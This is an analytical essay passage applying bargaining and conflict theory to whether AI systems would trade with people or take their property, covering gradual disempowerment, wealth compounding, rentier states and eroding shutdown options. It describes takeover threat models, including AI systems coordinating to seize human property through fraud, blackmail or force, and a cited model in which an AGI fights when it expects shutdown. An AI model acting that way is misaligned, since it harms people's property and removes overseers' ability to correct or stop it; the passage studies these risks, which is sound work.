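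*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyses bargaining in which two sides take turns making offers. When offers follow each other quickly and neither side has a good alternative, the more patient side gets more. Someone who discounts the future by 4% a year would get a fifth of the gains from a deal with an AI agent that discounts it by 1%. In this model, an alternative changes the deal only if it is worth more than its owner would get by continuing to bargain. A household with savings can afford to turn down a bad offer, so a loss of absolute wealth can weaken its position even if its share of total wealth stays the same.

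### Why rational parties usually avoid a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why war is puzzling if both sides are rational. In one example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

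In general, if side A would win with probability p, and a war would cost the two sides c(A) and c(B) as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between:

p − c(A) and p + c(B)

In the exchange beneath Leong's post, Barnett uses this result to predict that AI systems will trade with people rather than attack them. He argues that powerful groups mostly leave weaker ones alone because war is expensive, whatever they think of each other. He thinks the models hold no matter how much the two sides differ in goals or power, so anyone who denies that they apply to AI should explain what is wrong with them.

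A deal that both sides prefer to war exists at any level of inequality, but the range of such deals depends on each side's chance of winning. Suppose people own 9% of all resources, would win a war 1% of the time, and could make it cost the AI systems 5% of all resources. The AI systems then prefer peace only if people keep about 6% or less, so people could lose a third of their property without a war. Fearon's result is about avoiding war, and it doesn't protect the division of property that existed before bargaining.

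The philosopher Simon Goldstein also doubts that these models apply at every level of power. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* restricts its analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap widens, just as people who step on ant-hills do not consider the costs of war with the ants. In Fearon's terms, when the AI side's cost falls to zero, people keep at most what they could expect to win by fighting.

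### When a deal fails

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational sides might fight. They may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

If both players in the $100 example are sure of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, so no split can satisfy both. Wei Dai gave Barnett a similar example, in which the AI side expects to win with 99% probability and people think they have a 50% chance. Their expectations add up to 149%, so a deal is possible only if they believe their combined losses from a war would exceed 49% of everything at stake. Barnett agreed that human irrationality could cause such a war, but he did not see why replacing one irrational side with a rational one should make war more likely than it is among humans. Wei Dai answered that people have learned from many past wars how to judge a human enemy, but have no such experience with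 AI.

Goldstein adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure even in peacetime, since a score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to the chance of military victory. Many people may also refuse to believe that AI systems can resist at all, and so see no reason to bargain with them.

Trust is probably the harder problem. Wei Dai asked how people would know that AI systems that agreed to peace would not dispossess them later, after becoming even stronger. Fearon analyses the same problem between states. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, because the promise might stop its declining rival from attacking now, but nothing would make the rising state keep its word. The rival then attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Fearon argues that a Russian promise of restraint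 in the Balkans would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar trap. An AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight, and human authorities choose whether to trust it or try to shut it down. When the AGI has little to gain from confrontation, it is stable for both sides to hold back, but also for both to attack. Expecting an imminent shutdown gives the AGI more incentive to fight, and once that incentive is strong enough, the only stable outcome is for both to attack.

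Scholars widely accept the general framework, which treats war as a failure of bargaining. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how the academic theory of war changed to adopt this view. But the framework predicts individual wars poorly. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Barnett can fairly cite the theory to show that war is not inevitable, but it gives much weaker grounds for estimating how likely war is.

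### Is a tiny share worth taking?

Millidge expects the human part of the economy to become very small compared with the whole, and counts this as a protection, since AI systems would gain little by coordinating to take it. An illustrative contest helps to test this. Suppose people hold a share s of all resources, AI systems hold the rest, and the winner of a fight takes everything. The chance that people win is:

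w = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

Economist Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) compares formulas of this kind. In one family, the ratio of two sides' chances of winning equals the ratio of their forces raised to a power m, which measures how much an advantage in force matters. Here m is 2, so a side with three times the resources has nine times the chance of winning. The AI systems already own a share 1 − s and, if they fought, would own everything with probability 1 − w, so their average gain from fighting, before costs, is s − w.

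| Human share | Chance that people win | AI gain, as a share of all resources | AI gain, as a share of what people own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.15 | 60% |
| 9% | 1% | 0.08 | 89% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 99% |

The temptation to attack is greatest when people hold about a quarter of all resources. When they hold less, they are easier to beat, but the winner takes less from them. If m were 1, each side's chance of winning would equal its share of resources, so the gain would be zero in every row and any cost would make an attack a mistake. If m were 1/2, people with 9% would win about 24% of the time, and the attackers would lose resources on average.

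Whether Millidge is right depends on how much the AI systems would lose by seizing human property. Suppose they would lose 5% of all resources, however much they took. They would then gain from an attack only while people held between about 5% and 45% of resources, when people would be weak enough to beat but still have enough to be worth taking. Below 5%, people are safe for the reason Millidge gives. But in the worked case, people's share would be in the 5% to 45% range from year 18 to year 33.

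The protection disappears if the cost of seizing property shrinks in proportion to the amount taken. If the cost is a fifth of the property's value, an attack is profitable at every human share below about 41%, no matter how small. Gradual methods could have costs like this, since emptying one bank account by fraud doesn't require a war against humanity. Wei Dai thinks people might lose their property bit by bit through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft.

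A cost of attack that is fixed in units becomes a weaker deterrent over time, because human property keeps growing in the worked case even as its share falls. The average gain from seizing that property is 79 units in year 20, 365 in year 30 and 657 in year 40, so a cost of 400 units would deter an attack in year 30 but not in year 40. Millidge's argument therefore holds only if the cost grows at least as fast as what people own.

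Mohseni's model of selection among AI systems gives some support for the idea that a smaller human share of resources is easier to protect. In the model, some systems leave people a share, while others leave nothing and multiply faster because they keep more. The systems that leave nothing spread unless the average penalty for doing so is at least as large as the share the others give up. If monitors catch 20% of offenders and take half of their resources, the average penalty is 10%, enough to protect a human share of up to 10%.

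The difference matters more if the monitors are themselves AI systems and some of them turn greedy. With the same starting penalty, protection of a 9% share breaks down once a tenth of the systems are greedy, while protection of a 1% share lasts until nine-tenths are greedy.

People's property may also suddenly become more valuable. In 1868, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld compensation of more than $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. The Sioux held only a tiny share of American wealth before the seizure, but that did not protect them once gold was found on their land.

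### The weaker side may fight harder

The contest assumes that both sides commit all their resources. In practice, a poorer side may commit a much larger share than a richer one. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position for this reason. The richer side gains ground only when superior force is decisive enough.

Suppose people have 9 units of resources and AI systems have 91, and each side divides its units between production and fighting. The fighting determines how they split the output. Each side chooses the division that leaves it best off given what the other does. People then put all 9 units into fighting, because they have so much to gain from the AI systems' output.

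| Decisiveness (m) | Units AI systems spend on fighting | People's share of output | Units people end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 30% | 21 |
| 2 | 21 | 15% | 11 |
| 3 | 19 | 9% | 6 |
| 4 | 18 | 6% | 4 |

With m = 2, as in the seizure example, people end up with slightly more than they started with, but they produce nothing and total output falls by about 30%. The result assumes that a unit of force counts the same on both sides. If each AI unit counted for ten human ones, people would end up with about 8 units even at m = 1, fewer than they began with.

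Hirshleifer also uses the paradox to explain why politics moves income from the rich to the poor. The British voters who elected the Liberals in 1906 fit this account, since pensions mattered far more to them than a slightly higher tax did to a duke. Their votes let them act on that interest, whereas people without votes or weapons could care just as much about the outcome and have no means of influencing it.

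Hirshleifer's 1989 article gives another reason a weak side might keep some of the prize. When success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio, even a side that makes no effort keeps something. In one of his examples, a contender who values the prize at 400 spends about 66 on the contest, and one who values it at 100 spends nothing and still keeps 6.7%. Hirshleifer thinks this form fits conflicts in which the loser has places to hide and the winner gets tired or distracted, because collecting all the spoils then takes a lot of effort. These conditions might not hold for AI systems, which might never get tired and would not find it hard to locate property held in electronic accounts.

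### Protection by law

In response to worries about force, Barnett argues that nearly everyone already lives with a similar imbalance of power. If the rest of the world decided to kill any one person or take her possessions, she could not stop it. The law protects her and society enforces it, so she doesn't live in fear. Barnett sees no reason why the law could not protect people in the same way from AI systems that are collectively far stronger.

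Another forum user asked him whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitats. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because chimpanzees never had laws, while AI systems would enter an economy that already has human courts and contracts. But it still raises the question of why AI systems would keep obeying rules that humans could no longer enforce.

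Property is secure among people largely because almost everyone is weak alone. A thief is outnumbered by people who could be the next victim, so most of them gain from a rule against theft. The rule becomes less secure when the majority can clearly distinguish a group from itself and be confident that its own property will not be taken next. In 1972, Idi Amin ordered most of Uganda's Asian population to leave within 90 days, and his government took over their businesses and homes. Each of them had been outmatched by the rest of society for years, as Barnett describes, and the law had protected them until the government stopped enforcing it. The damage to Uganda's economy did not prevent the expulsion.

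Humans would be easy to distinguish from AI systems, but AI systems that owned property under the same laws might not want to deny humans the protection of those laws, for the reason Assadi gives. A court that let one AI system rob people might make other systems doubt that their own assets were secure, and the harm from that doubt would grow with AI wealth, as Millidge's argument requires. But the systems could also agree to respect each other's property but not human property. Millidge expects intelligent systems to be very good at cooperating, which would also make such an agreement easier.

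Mohseni objects that binding laws only move the problem to whoever enforces them. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. A built-in constraint that makes an AI obey is a form of alignment. Rights to trade and own property give AI systems a reason to cooperate with people only while continued trade is worth more than breaking the agreement. Comparative advantage implies that people could still add something to AI production, but the model requires them to add more than the share they need.

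That leaves concern for people as the remaining protection once an AI neither needs nor fears them. In Mohseni's model, the weight that such an AI must put on human welfare is at least:

κx / (κx + b)

Here κ (kappa) is the AI's output per unit of resources and b, about 0.63, is people's welfare before AI. If people need 10% of resources, the minimum weight is about 0.61 when κ is 10 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. These weights depend on how one measures the two kinds of welfare, so only the trend is meaningful. If technology reduces the share that people need as fast as it raises κ, the minimum weight stays at 0.61.

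This is the best version of the claim that keeping people alive will take few resources. Mohseni doubts it because technology can reduce a person's need for land, food and energy only so far, while an AI with unbounded goals of the kind Bales describes could always use more. The problem largely disappears if an AI can get what it wants without human property.

### When relative gains matter

International relations scholars have argued for decades over whether states should care about absolute or relative gains. The question about AI is very similar, because humans, like states, can grow richer while a rival grows richer faster.

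In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states reject deals that benefit them if a rival gains more. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as:

V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state worries about the gap between them. A trade that gives people 5 units and AI systems 25 is worth 5 − 20k to people, so they should refuse it if k is above 0.25.

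Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry weakens quickly when there are more than two states. A state that refuses an unequal deal falls behind states that accept similar ones, so refusing may worsen its relative position. The same reasoning applies to people if there are many independent AI systems and many human groups. It applies much less if the AI systems act as one bloc, as in the company vote where 51 coordinated votes left people with no power.

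Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, explained why a state that cares only about its own absolute gains might still have to care whether a rival gains more. If fighting would do the rival little harm, it can use a larger gain now to conquer the state later, and cooperation breaks down. The same states accept unequal gains without concern when fighting would do enough harm to rule out force. Fearon cites Powell's models for a related point about two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but repeated dealings cannot build trust between them, because whoever trusts wrongly may be killed before the next round.

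Suppose people hold 25 of 100 units, and a trade would leave them with 30 of 200. They gain 5 units, but their share falls from 25% to 15%. In the contest with m = 2, their chance of winning falls from 10% to 3%, so the amount they could expect to hold by force falls from 10 units to 6. They should accept the trade if force is ruled out, but otherwise they may soon lose the extra 5 units.

Powell's result implies that relative gains matter only when the stronger side can turn its lead into force. Laws, elections and regulators can also be used to take property, so relative gains would matter if AI systems could buy political influence with their wealth, even if they had no weapons.

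### States that do not need their people

States might protect people's property even if AI systems would not, but only if governments have a reason to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed citizens' taxes, work and support, and that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would need these less.

Oil states offer the nearest existing test. Political scientists call a state that relies on income from natural resources a rentier state. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross proposed that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. Oil may also make countries richer without the changes in education and work that usually accompany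 democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil and mineral wealth fuels authoritarianism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the 19th century. They found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian in the long run, and if anything did the opposite. In 2014, Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed their data and found a harmful effect from about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the oil income, and the effect appeared after governments took control of it.

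These studies moderately support the claim that a government with its own income listens less to its people. They also suggest that the effect depends on who collects the money. If AI profits stay with private companies, governments may resemble oil states before the 1970s, though the companies would then have a great deal of influence themselves.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AI does most valuable work, companies and governments will have little reason to invest in people's health, education or freedom, much as some oil states neglect citizens they don't need. They recommend spreading AI tools that make people more productive and strengthening democratic institutions before that happens.

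The oil states complicate their argument in two ways. First, some of them treat their citizens generously. Qatar charges its citizens no income tax and gives them free healthcare, though it hardly needs their labour. Second, nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have far fewer rights. Employers need these workers as a group but can replace any one of them, so the workers do not have much power. This is what Mohseni's result about identical suppliers predicts, and it suggests that keeping people employed would not be enough to preserve their influence.

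Oil also leaves a government dependent on people in ways that AI might not. Even the richest oil state needs soldiers, police and officials, and a ruler can fall if they refuse orders. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it now keeps much of the income in a public fund. Its voters could insist on the fund partly because oil could not replace them as police officers, tax inspectors or judges.

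## Whether today's shares decide the long-run future

Given enough time, a small difference in saving can shift almost all wealth from one group to another. Suppose, as in the earlier example of capital ownership, that people own 99% of all wealth and AI systems own 1%. This time both earn 10% a year, but people spend 4 percentage points of their return and AI systems reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows by 6% a year and AI wealth by 10%, so the ratio of human to AI wealth, which starts at 99 to 1, is multiplied by 1.06/1.10, or about 0.964, each year.

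| Year | Human share | Human wealth, as a multiple of year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 94% | 18 |
| 124 | 50% | 1,370 |
| 200 | 6% | 115,000 |
| 248 | 1% | 1.9 million |

People get richer every year, and their spending rises at the same rate. A bigger head start would help them less than one might expect, since AI systems that began with 0.01% of all wealth instead of 1% would still reach half after 249 years. Cutting human spending from 4 percentage points to 2 would cause about the same delay as that smaller starting share.

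Assuming equal returns may be generous to people. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that AI systems will probably end up owning the capital. Fast technical change creates new kinds of assets that ordinary index funds miss, and AI systems will know more about them than people do. If people earned 8% and still spent 4 points of it, their share would fall to half after 82 years.

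Trammell and Patel add that cautious investing has a similar effect. If everyone saves at the same rate, nearly all wealth eventually goes to those who invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which sets how much to risk on each bet for the fastest long-run growth. People who prefer safer investments would lose wealth share even if they spent nothing.

### What would stop the slide

A modest but lasting tax on AI systems' wealth would keep the human share from shrinking to nothing. If AI systems paid 1% of their wealth each year, a tenth of their return, and people reinvested the proceeds, the human share would settle at 25%. It would settle at 50% with a 2% tax and 75% with a 3% tax. For a given tax rate, the share ends at the same level wherever it starts, so a tax that began only after the share had fallen to 1% would gradually bring it back up.

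Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare many such policies in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They argue that once AI can do all essential work, only policies that spread the ownership of computers and robots, or the income from them, would reduce inequality for long. In their model, capital owned by autonomous AI systems affects a country's people exactly as foreign-owned capital does, because the income goes elsewhere in both cases. They assume that AI remains aligned with human interests, so their model does not cover systems that resist the tax.

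Limits on saving could also work. US law requires charitable foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest a similar minimum for individuals. If AI systems had to spend 4% of their wealth each year, the ratio in the example would stay at 99 to 1. But a 5% minimum does little when capital earns 50% a year, and savers can evade it by counting investments such as research as spending.

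If AI systems could not own anything, they would have no wealth to compound. Arbel and colleagues expect their proposed algorithmic corporations to accumulate resources and perhaps control much of the economy, though people would own the shares. They count on human voters to tax and regulate these companies. They also suggest that taxes might distort AI behaviour less than human behaviour, since an AI system may not value leisure.

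All of these rules would have to survive for centuries. A tax that voters passed easily in year 10 would need defenders in year 200, when people would hold 6% of all wealth if it lapsed. Each time people agreed to weaken the tax, they would have less wealth to resist further weakening.

### Concessions that weaken the next bargain

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analysed this problem for states that dispute territory. Land provides soldiers and taxes, so a state that gives up a province faces a stronger rival the following year. Fearon found that such a state usually gives up the first province rather than fight, even though it knows that more demands will follow.

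In the model, one side proposes a division each year. The other accepts it or starts a war in which the loser is eliminated, and the chance of winning depends on how much each side held the year before. Suppose that AI systems make the proposals, people respond, and each side's chance of winning equals its share. The AI systems do best by demanding just enough to leave people indifferent between accepting and fighting. Fearon's solution can then be written as:

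yearly loss = k × (1 − δ)

Here k is what a war would cost people, as a fraction of the value of all present and future resources, and δ (delta) is the weight they give to next year relative to this year. If k is 10% and δ is 0.9, people's share of resources falls by one percentage point a year. If they start with half of all resources, they have nothing left after 50 years, even without a war.

People accept each step because it is no worse for them than war. At the outset, keeping half forever would be worth 50% of everything. A war would be worth 40%, since they would win half the time and lose 10 points to the fighting. The slow decline is also worth about 40%, because the late years, when they own little, barely count. If the disputed resources had no effect on power, people would lose 10 points at once and keep the remaining 40% for good.

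More patient people lose their share more slowly. If δ is 0.99, they lose a tenth of a percentage point a year and the decline takes 500 years. If δ is 0.8, which might describe a government that rarely looks past the next election, the decline takes 25 years.

The result changes when power is more or less sensitive to share. With k at 10% and δ at 0.9, Fearon's formulas give:

| Effect of one point of share on the chance of winning | Human share in the long run |
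|---|---|
| Half a point | 30%, from any starting share |
| One point | 0%, from any starting share |
| Two points | 90% if people start above 60%, and 0% if they start below |

When the effect is half a point, a small side fights better than its size suggests. People who began with 10% would have such good odds that the AI systems would have to give them more. When the effect is two points, each loss makes the next demand harder to refuse, and a small early lead decides which side prevails. People who start above 60% stop at 90%. They would lose 10% even in a war they were sure to win, so they let the AI systems keep that much. The seizure contest in the previous section, with m = 2, is equally sensitive near an even split. Today's shares therefore determine the long-run outcome only if power depends strongly on share.

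The result in the middle row of the table also depends on who makes the offers, and it could be very different if people made them or if both sides had to agree to any change. The other two patterns hold under almost any bargaining procedure that lets either side fight, although the exact figures change. With half a point and equal war costs, people could end up with anything from 30% to 70%.

### When a side would rather resist early

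The gradual decline stays peaceful because the stronger side can make its demands as small as it likes, and each one changes the balance only slightly. But some concessions necessarily change it a lot. Fearon describes two states separated by a river, each safe as long as it holds its own bank. A state that gave up a strip of its bank would suddenly be open to conquest, and its rival could not credibly promise to stop there.

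In Fearon's version, a jump of any size in the chance of winning can cause a war if the states are patient enough. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that this happens only because the losses from war become negligible to very patient states. If war destroys a fraction d of everything, the jump must be larger than d/(1 − d) to cause a war. That threshold is about 5 percentage points if war destroys 5%, and 25 points if it destroys 20%. If war destroys half, no jump is large enough.

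Suppose people would have a 60% chance of winning a conflict with AI systems this year, but only 30% after handing over the army and the power grid, and a conflict would destroy 20% of all resources. If people fight now, they can expect 60% of the remaining 80%, or 48% of the original total. After the handover, the AI systems could expect 56% by force, so people could count on no more than 44%. People would therefore rather resist now, even if the AI systems offered them half, because the AI systems could later take more than that by force. But in Fearon's example, the same people would give up everything if they did so one percentage point at a time, because each year of peace makes up for the point they lose.

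Powell's account of the 1930s includes both kinds of behaviour. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany, partly because they did not know how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became increasingly sure that no settlement they could accept would satisfy him, and this better information made them readier to fight.

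The need to stay on guard can also be a reason to act early. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might become so expensive that the United States would have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. Suppose people are sure of keeping half of all resources but must use a tenth of the total every year to watch AI systems. They are left with 40%, less than the 48% they could expect from a fight. The United States did not start that war, so a leader may see the logic and still reject it.

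A rising side can sometimes avoid the conflict by bargaining over its own growth. A state can abandon a weapons programme or pull its troops back from a border. AI systems, or the companies that run them, could accept a limit on chips or the number of copies. This would reassure people only if they could check that the limit held.

### What makes a loss permanent

In the opening example, a single transfer to humans of at most half of all AI wealth would restore an even split in any year, however small the human share had become. The loss becomes permanent when nobody can make that transfer.

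*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses one quantity, from 0 to 1, for how much effective influence people have at a given time, and another for the probability that they keep or eventually regain their influence, given some process driven by AI. A country under foreign occupation could have almost no influence but a high chance of regaining it if its allies were winning the war. People who owned 40% of everything could have more influence than that country but a much lower chance of keeping or regaining it if AI systems ran the courts and the police.

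On this account, neither a long period without influence nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims it is permanent has to explain why every realistic way of regaining influence would stay closed. The paper also argues that handing over decisions is not enough to make the loss permanent, since people often do this and keep the right to revise the arrangement. They might still be able to replace the AI systems, overrule them or change the rules they follow.

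*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) lists several ways in which people could lose their influence for good even with an off switch, which seems to offer a way back. The people in charge might hand over power willingly, or the law might lock the arrangement in. Shutting the systems down might cost too much. Organisations that kept a human veto might lose out to those that did not, and people might never manage to act together.

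Shutting down AI agents can become more harmful over time without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose AI agents plan a country's freight, and its food shops hold three days of stock. In the first year, the human planners the agents replaced are still available, so switching the agents off causes a few weeks of delays. Twenty years later, training new planners would take six months, so switching the agents off would cause hunger, even though the off switch still works as before.

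Competition can make a human veto too expensive to keep. If one freight company waits two hours for a person to approve each change of route and its rival does not, customers will move to the rival. Each company could restore human approval at any time, but the first to do so would lose business unless all the others followed.

Mitochondria, which Mohseni cites, are an extreme case of dependence that one side cannot undo. These parts of a cell supply most of its energy and descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes moved into the nucleus of the host cell, which put the host in control. Mitochondria are extraordinarily numerous and well supplied, but they can no longer live on their own. A humanity that was prosperous but could not regain self-rule would be in a similar position.

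Trammell and Patel think people could keep some leverage after their labour loses its value, because power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed. AI may make weapons such as engineered viruses available to many more people. They do not recommend blackmail, but they think a society with some imagination could keep real power widely spread. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author objected that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have a reason to see a large, free population as a danger. The objection seems right for viruses but is weaker for sabotage of power lines or chip factories, which machines need more than people do.

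### Losing control of later generations

Beren Millidge argues that every generation so far has lost control of what came after it, so AI would not be taking away a control that people now have. He writes that humanity has no working way to pass on its values faithfully, and that today's values differ dramatically from those of a century ago. Parents have at best a moderate effect on their children's beliefs, and their effect on later generations shrinks rapidly.

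If each generation keeps 80% of its parents' values, only 11% of the original values remain after ten generations, or about 250 years. The human share in the opening example takes about as long to fall to 1%. Someone who would accept her descendants abandoning nine-tenths of her values may wonder why she should object to the fall in human share.

One difference between losing influence to descendants and losing it to AI systems is that descendants can still change their minds. The Victorians lost control of the future to their grandchildren, who could keep, reject or revive Victorian ideas. If AI systems hold nearly all influence and people have no way to regain it, no later human generation can do the same.

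Millidge's own view of AI strengthens this reply. He expects that AI systems could copy themselves almost without error, so their values would change far less than values do in biological reproduction. He concedes in a footnote that the present may be an exception to the historical pattern, because a single dominant power, expansion into space and exact copying of minds create a small chance that one set of values will last. If one did, the values that prevail during the transition could matter for much longer than any earlier generation's did.

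### A billionth of the stars

Millidge also argues that a tiny share of a large enough total would be plenty. He puts the number of galaxies in the observable universe at 200 billion to about a trillion, and expects AI civilisation to spread through much of it. If people received a billionth of the stars, they would have the equivalent of hundreds of galaxies, enough for trillions of people to live in abundance for billions of years.

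The figure of hundreds of galaxies is probably too high. Because space is expanding, a ship that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach only about 5% of the observable universe. A billionth of that would be about 10 to 50 galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, even 10 galaxies would hold more than 100 stars for every person now alive.

It is harder to explain why people's share would stop falling at a billionth. At the rates in the opening example, it would reach a billionth after about 680 years and a billionth of a billionth after another 560. Growth of 10% a year could not continue that long, because if energy use grew as fast as the economy, it would exceed the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way within 600 years. People's share would therefore fall more slowly as growth ran into physical limits, and they might keep the share they held at that point.

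Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* explains how today's shares could shape the long-run future. If star systems are very easy to defend, their first owners could in principle hold them forever. Later trade and gifts would change who owns what, but the first division would still strongly influence the final one.

This appears to contradict Fearon's main model, where a military balance that favours defence makes the starting shares irrelevant, but defence is strong there in a different sense. In that model, defence is strong when a small state still has a fair chance of winning a war outright, which it can use to demand more. In space, defence might be strong because nobody can take anything from anybody. Threats would then achieve nothing, and the initial division would stay. Fearon notes that this kind of defensive advantage widens the range of stable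 divisions.

Before that point, people might lose even the billionth to competition among AI systems. Millidge accepts that intense competition will slowly eliminate any resources that go to people, and that people might get nothing if a single AI system dominated and did not care about them. He thinks intense competition is far from certain, because AI systems could cooperate unusually well, stars are too far apart for easy conquest, and nearly perfect copying leaves little variation for evolution to act on. Helping humans might even be a way for AI systems to show one another that they can be trusted. Rich countries give roughly 0.3% of their income in foreign aid, a share about three million times as large as a billionth, although in that case both givers and receivers are human.

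How long a gift would survive competition depends on its size. Suppose a system that gives people a billionth of its resources multiplies a billionth more slowly in each generation than one that gives nothing. The selfish system would need about 690 million generations to double its size relative to the other. If a generation took a day, that would be almost two million years, which is still short compared with the life of most stars. As in Mohseni's selection model, a penalty as large as the gift would remove the advantage. Enforcement could therefore be very weak in Millidge's case, but it would have to last almost forever.

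The disagreement depends on when people's share stops falling and what they can still do by then. Someone whose wants are easily satisfied can accept a billionth of the stars if she trusts that nobody will take it, but someone who always wants more done with the universe's resources cannot. Both have reason to care whether people can change course if the arrangement goes badly. The share of wealth is a poor early sign that people are losing that ability, since they still own 98.6% of everything ten years into the opening example.
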